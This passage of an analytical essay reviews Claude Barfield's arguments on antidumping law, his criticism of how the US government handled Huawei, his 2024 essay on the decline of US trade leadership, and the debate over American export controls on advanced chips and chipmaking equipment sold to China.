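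He concedes that predation, as economists now define it, is extremely rare, but argues that a closed home market may still let a less efficient industry win over time. An old plant working at full capacity can have lower unit costs than a modern one at half capacity. Firms with a closed home market can keep prices high there, run their plants full and sell the surplus abroad. Their foreign rivals cannot do the same in return, so they lose sales, their unit costs rise and investors put their money elsewhere.

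Howell's longest example is Britain before 1914, which left its market open while tariffs protected the German and American steelmakers that dumped steel there. In 1915 British firms could make 5,000 tons of shell-quality steel a week, but the government wanted 35,700. The example is weak evidence, because British industry had many other troubles, and Howell accepts that dumping was not the main cause of its decline. His modern steel cases are stronger. In 1990 European authorities found that Avesta, a Swedish company another critic of antidumping had held up as a model competitor, belonged to a secret cartel that divided up markets. Howell counts 43 American antidumping actions after 1980 against European steel products that were under cartel restrictions at the time.

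Howell also interprets the memory-chip dispute quite differently from Barfield. In his account, Japanese dumping drove out most American producers, and the Japanese firms then cut output together and caused a worldwide shortage. Prices did not jump in the same way for EPROMs, which American firms had continued to make. Irwin agrees about that contrast. It is the best evidence for Howell's view because it suggests that losing the American producers made later price rises easier.

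But Irwin's figures weaken the first half of the story. Japan's share of American DRAM consumption fell from 29.3% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985, and weaker demand explains three-quarters of the American chip industry's lost revenue that year. Japanese firms were losing money and laying off workers too. Japan's output cuts were also a natural way to deliver the higher prices Washington had demanded, and the agreement may have helped its firms to collude. High prices then drew South Korean producers into the market, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting monopoly.

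Barfield and Howell disagree most sharply over what evidence should count. Barfield cites two Cato Institute scholars who argue that widespread below-cost sales at home indicate that no sanctuary market exists, because a sanctuary should keep home prices high. By that reasoning, the firm with the $4 chip should not be penalized. Howell would reply that large Japanese electronics groups could cover losses on chips with profits from other protected products, so prices in one market cannot settle the matter. This reply is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the whole company, which American law did not require petitioners to produce.

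### What Barfield would put in its place

Barfield's most ambitious proposal is to repeal antidumping law and leave the matter to antitrust authorities. They would ask whether the low prices were likely to reduce the number of competitors, how much of the market the exporters would hold if the complainants left, whether the exporters could plausibly collude, and how easily new firms could enter. He knew Congress would not agree. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 4 for a resolution advising the president against major changes to the trade laws. The Cato Institute thought the Clinton administration's refusal to discuss antidumping contributed significantly to the collapse of the WTO's Seattle talks in 1999. Barfield still wanted reformers to make the basic case first, because domestic producers had often turned technical reforms to their own advantage.

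If antidumping law had to stay, Barfield would require petitioners to identify the closed market or other distortion abroad and show that it caused the harmful dumping. Exporters could respond with their own evidence. In an industry with many producers worldwide, officials would presume that no harmful dumping was taking place unless someone showed that a cartel existed. In an industry with few producers, the two governments would first negotiate to open the closed market, and duties would follow only if the talks failed.

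This is his best proposal, because it takes the sanctuary-market argument seriously and requires evidence. It would also allow action against the steel cartels Howell describes, if someone could prove they existed. That may be difficult because, as Howell points out, cartels are secret and American agencies had largely stopped collecting information about them. Barfield would give the agency only limited powers to investigate, so some cartels would probably escape action.

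His third reform is a national-interest test, in which the ITC would weigh the costs to consumers and to companies that use the imports. Both groups could appear before it. In the longer term, he would let the president change the outcome at the end of some cases. He thought this more honest than relying on the commissioners, most of whom he dismissed as "political hacks". But a president can also favour protection, and twenty years later Barfield complained that Trump had done so with his steel tariffs.

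Finally, he would move cases from antidumping to safeguards, which do not involve accusing anyone of unfair trade. Under safeguards, the president can shape the remedy and consider the whole economy, and the industry has to produce a plan to become more competitive. WTO rules limit the protection to four years, with one possible extension of four more. Barfield borrows from the trade lawyer John Jackson the idea that countries with different economic systems need an "interface mechanism" between them. Howell uses the same phrase to defend antidumping, so both men accept the need for such a mechanism but disagree about whether it should be safeguards or antidumping.

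Industries have had good reason to prefer antidumping petitions to safeguards. American firms filed 750 antidumping petitions between 1979 and 1995, but only 65 safeguard petitions between 1975 and 1996, of which just eleven led to import restrictions. A safeguard requires "serious" injury, a harder test than the "material" injury required for antidumping duties, and WTO rulings against American safeguards made them even less attractive. Barfield was willing to consider a lower standard for safeguards, but making them easier to win could simply add to total protection. He therefore proposed that an industry that won a safeguard would lose its existing antidumping duties on the same products and could not seek new ones while the safeguard lasted.

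An appendix to the paper lists more modest changes to the WTO's antidumping rules. Officials would normally have to count below-cost home sales, could no longer use zeroing, and could charge no more than the duty needed to remove the injury. Barfield welcomed a 2001 Appellate Body ruling against the European Union on zeroing, but he wanted governments to write the ban into the agreement, a position consistent with his book on the WTO. He was less happy with another ruling that year, which required officials to separate the effects of dumping from every other cause of an industry's troubles. He thought this standard was probably impossible to meet and feared a backlash that would weaken the injury test. He proposed that officials should only have to show that dumping by itself was a substantial cause of the injury.

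## His writing on China, Huawei and chip export controls

In his work on antidumping, Barfield wanted industries seeking protection to show which foreign practice had harmed them. He asked the US government for similar proof in his writing on Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, although the charge was possible spying rather than low prices. Huawei's equipment carries phone calls and data, and a supplier of such equipment may be able to build in hidden access or add it later through a software update.

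### Huawei in the American market

*Telecoms and the Huawei conundrum* (Barfield, 2011) uses Huawei to examine Chinese direct investment in the United States. Huawei was by then the world's second-largest telecoms equipment company. Barfield noted that it operated in 140 countries and supplied 45 of the 50 largest operators. His Policy Forum author profile says the study explores Huawei's commitment to long-term investment in the United States.

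Huawei had found few chances to show that commitment. In 2008 it tried to invest in 3Com, an American network security firm. The plan failed after objections from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. CFIUS stopped another attempt in mid-2010, involving 2Wire and Motorola, according to *Huawei CFIUS Redux* (Flicker and Parsons, 2011). Press reports in both cases cited suspected ties between Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and the Chinese military and intelligence agencies, which Huawei strongly denied.

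The Obama administration was meanwhile courting Chinese investors. In March 2012, AEI held a public discussion of Barfield's study that focused on this apparent contradiction, and Voice of America broadcast it to a Chinese audience. VOA's announcement, *中国对美电信投资* (2012), lists William Plummer, a Huawei vice-president, on the panel with Barfield. Derek Scissors, then at the Heritage Foundation, also spoke. He later moved to AEI and criticised loopholes in the chip controls.

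Barfield gave his own recommendation in *What to Do about Huawei?* (Barfield 2012), an article about a quarrel between the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Holman Jenkins and three members of Congress. Jenkins thought keeping Huawei out probably did not make the United States safer. Beijing would put a very successful business at risk if it forced the company to install a "Trojan horse", and the intelligence it gained would soon lose its value. Huawei equipment was also spreading around the world, and smaller American carriers such as Clearwire and Leap Wireless already used it.

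Jenkins's first argument is more convincing for routine spying than for a war or serious crisis, when the Chinese government might care little about Huawei's sales. His second argument shows that American policy was inconsistent, but the government could also have fixed that by removing the equipment from the smaller networks.

Barfield summarises these arguments without saying that he accepts them. He himself objects to the procedure. CFIUS reviews takeovers, so it has no authority over a phone company's equipment purchases, and officials had used other kinds of pressure. The members of Congress cited cases in which agencies warned phone companies that they would lose all future government business if they signed a contract with Huawei. They then alluded to classified material that they could not describe. Barfield calls such interventions *ex parte*, meaning that officials acted without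 hearing the other side, and says they undermine American appeals to China to respect due process and the rule of law.

A White House task force and the House Intelligence Committee were both conducting inquiries, and the committee's staff had spent a week at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Barfield wanted both bodies to publish their findings. Paraphrasing his earlier writing, he said, "If these are bad guys, say so. If nothing has been uncovered, butt out."

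The demand for published evidence is fair when officials accuse a company of wrongdoing, but it suits a security risk less well. Part of the worry about Huawei was what Beijing could order it to do in future, so an investigator could find no misconduct and still advise against letting the company build a national network. Publishing evidence can also expose the people or methods that produced it.

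On 8 October 2012, the House committee concluded that using equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, posed a risk to American economic and national security, according to *China Cyber Threat* (Scissors and Bucci, 2012). Neither of Barfield's two alternatives covered this conclusion, since a company can pose a risk without having done anything wrong. Scissors and Bucci wanted Congress to take important parts of the report seriously, because telecoms is one of the few industries where security concerns are acute. But they warned against using the report as an excuse for protectionism, since most Chinese firms posed no threat.

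Barfield returned to Huawei when phone companies were preparing to build 5G mobile networks. By then, much of the argument was about networks outside the United States. AEI (2019) published an item with him on Huawei and "the battle for Europe". On the Ricochet podcast *Huawei and the Battle to Build the 5G Backbone*, he was asked whether Huawei equipment in European networks threatened international security, and how far Washington should go to help the company's European competitors. One listener was surprised that he mentioned only Ericsson and Nokia as rivals, and no American firm.

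In August 2020, Barfield published an article on whether the United States needed a large financial or technology company to speed up 5G and, in the words of its title, "thwart Huawei" (Barfield, 2020). He had questioned in 2012 whether the government had a case against the company, but this title presents stopping it as a goal. His view may well have hardened, though editors often choose titles, and he is not known to have withdrawn his demand for published evidence.

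### The strategic cost of American retreat

Barfield's February 2024 essay, *The Twilight of US Trade Leadership*, describes China as both a difficult trading partner and a rival economic system. He says the American retreat from trade leadership does strategic as well as economic damage because of the rise of China's "authoritarian state-capitalist model". That model combines heavy public subsidies with protection of Chinese technology and economic coercion of other countries.

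Barfield argues that Trump's trade policy rested on whims and false beliefs. Trump believed that trading partners pay for American tariffs, when American consumers and businesses do. He also believed that trade policy is the main influence on the trade balance, which economists usually explain by how much a country saves and invests. His belief that the WTO always rules against the United States exaggerates a real pattern, since most governments that defend a measure at the WTO lose.

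Barfield called the national security reason for the steel and aluminium tariffs "spurious", and pointed out that Trump had applied them even to allies. Biden kept them, and American officials refused to accept a WTO decision that the tariffs broke the rules.

In the essay, Barfield also commented briefly on the blockade of the Appellate Body, listing "dawdling" over proposals to restart dispute settlement among Trump's worst policies that Biden had continued. He had spent years criticising the WTO's judges, but he evidently did not want the system left idle. He did not say whether he still wanted his 2001 reforms included in its revival.

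Much of his strategic argument concerns who writes trade rules while the United States is absent. Other governments, including China's, had gone ahead with trade pacts and notified the WTO of 36. He says the Trans-Pacific agreement, which the United States promoted and then left, was the first major trade pact with a chapter on electronic commerce. Members can slow China's application to join, but Barfield thinks it may eventually succeed. That would give China a say in how the agreement develops while the United States has none.

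Barfield thought Biden's reversal on digital trade was the most damaging. The United States had supported the free flow of data, had long opposed laws that force companies to store data in a particular country, and had tried to protect firms' source code. In 2023 its officials withdrew from the WTO talks on these rules, saying they needed more "policy space". Barfield blamed this on "misguided progressivism and trade union muscle", and noted that Senator Ron Wyden, a Biden ally, had called it a "win" for China. He is too quick to dismiss the officials' reason, since a treaty promise to let data move freely can limit what Congress may later do about privacy. But by leaving the talks, Washington also lost the chance to negotiate exceptions.

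In an April 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for a "new Washington Consensus" that relied on industrial policy instead of free trade agreements. He argued that economic integration had not stopped China from subsidising its industries on a huge scale or expanding its military ambitions. Barfield cites the economist Lawrence Summers, a former Obama adviser, against the speech's "aggressive economic nationalism", but does not directly answer Sullivan's point about China.

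New trade agreements among other countries would leave China's subsidies in place, but they could give its neighbours more customers elsewhere, so a threat from Beijing to stop buying their goods would matter less. This is probably the best way to connect Barfield's economics with his strategic claim. The claim would be more convincing with an example of a government that had resisted Chinese pressure because it had such an agreement.

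### Controls on advanced chips

In his speech, Sullivan also defended American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. Barfield does not discuss those limits in his essay, and his position on them could not be documented. His books and the views of other AEI scholars do not establish it.

The Commerce Department introduced the main controls in October 2022. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, the rule restricted China's direct access to the most advanced American chips, to chip-design software and to chipmaking equipment and its components. It also covered foreign manufacturers that used American technology. All high-end chips had some American connection and China had no equally good substitutes, so the rule could affect supplies from almost anywhere.

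The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. According to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), the controls came to include high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. The last set, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put restrictions and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies.

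The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule and changed direction more than once on which chips Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but reversed that decision in July. In December it relaxed the controls on the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department has since approved licences for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Some analysts fear that Nvidia will fill Chinese orders with manufacturing capacity that could have produced equal or better chips for American customers. As of June 2026 the administration still said that the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, should not go to China.

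Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power over the internet. The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on this practice on 16 November 2026, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies national security. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) discusses what the restriction means for industry and for competition with China. A week after the rule was issued, Scissors and Wong were still accusing Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, but presents a middle path as more likely.

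The case for the controls depends heavily on chipmaking machines. Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine ones. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* argues that American and allied controls have kept EUV machines out of China. It says that Huawei, which now also makes AI chips, produces only a fraction of the American-led industry's output, and that Chinese AI laboratories therefore lack the computing power to serve users worldwide. Rhodium adds a reason for urgency by making recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, central to the debate. If that process depends on computing power, an early shortage could leave China further behind with each generation of models.

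The AEI report also argues that the controls left a serious gap, because China can still use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to print large numbers of advanced chips. It proposes regulating machines by what they can do, refusing licences by default for sales to any buyer in China, and restricting the servicing of DUV machines already there. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, likewise urged a House subcommittee to strengthen the controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had worked on export controls at the White House. It makes sense to give machines priority over chips, because a country that buys a machine can use it to make chips for years.

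CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts the security case for keeping the most advanced chip technology from China but doubts that restrictions are enough by themselves. China has responded with an all-out effort to replace foreign chips with its own. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, eight years before the main American rule. China would probably have tried to replace American suppliers without the controls, though they may have made the effort more urgent.

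Barfield's objection to the government's treatment of Huawei is a weaker argument against controls of this kind. These controls depend largely on what a chip or machine can do, so officials do not need to show that a particular buyer has misbehaved. His demand for evidence applies more directly when the government restricts a company by name.

His complaint about tariffs on allies is more relevant to export controls. The United States cannot by itself keep EUV machines out of China, because the Dutch company ASML makes them. It needs the Dutch government to block sales that would benefit Dutch industry, and that may be harder to ask for after imposing tariffs on European steel on national security grounds.
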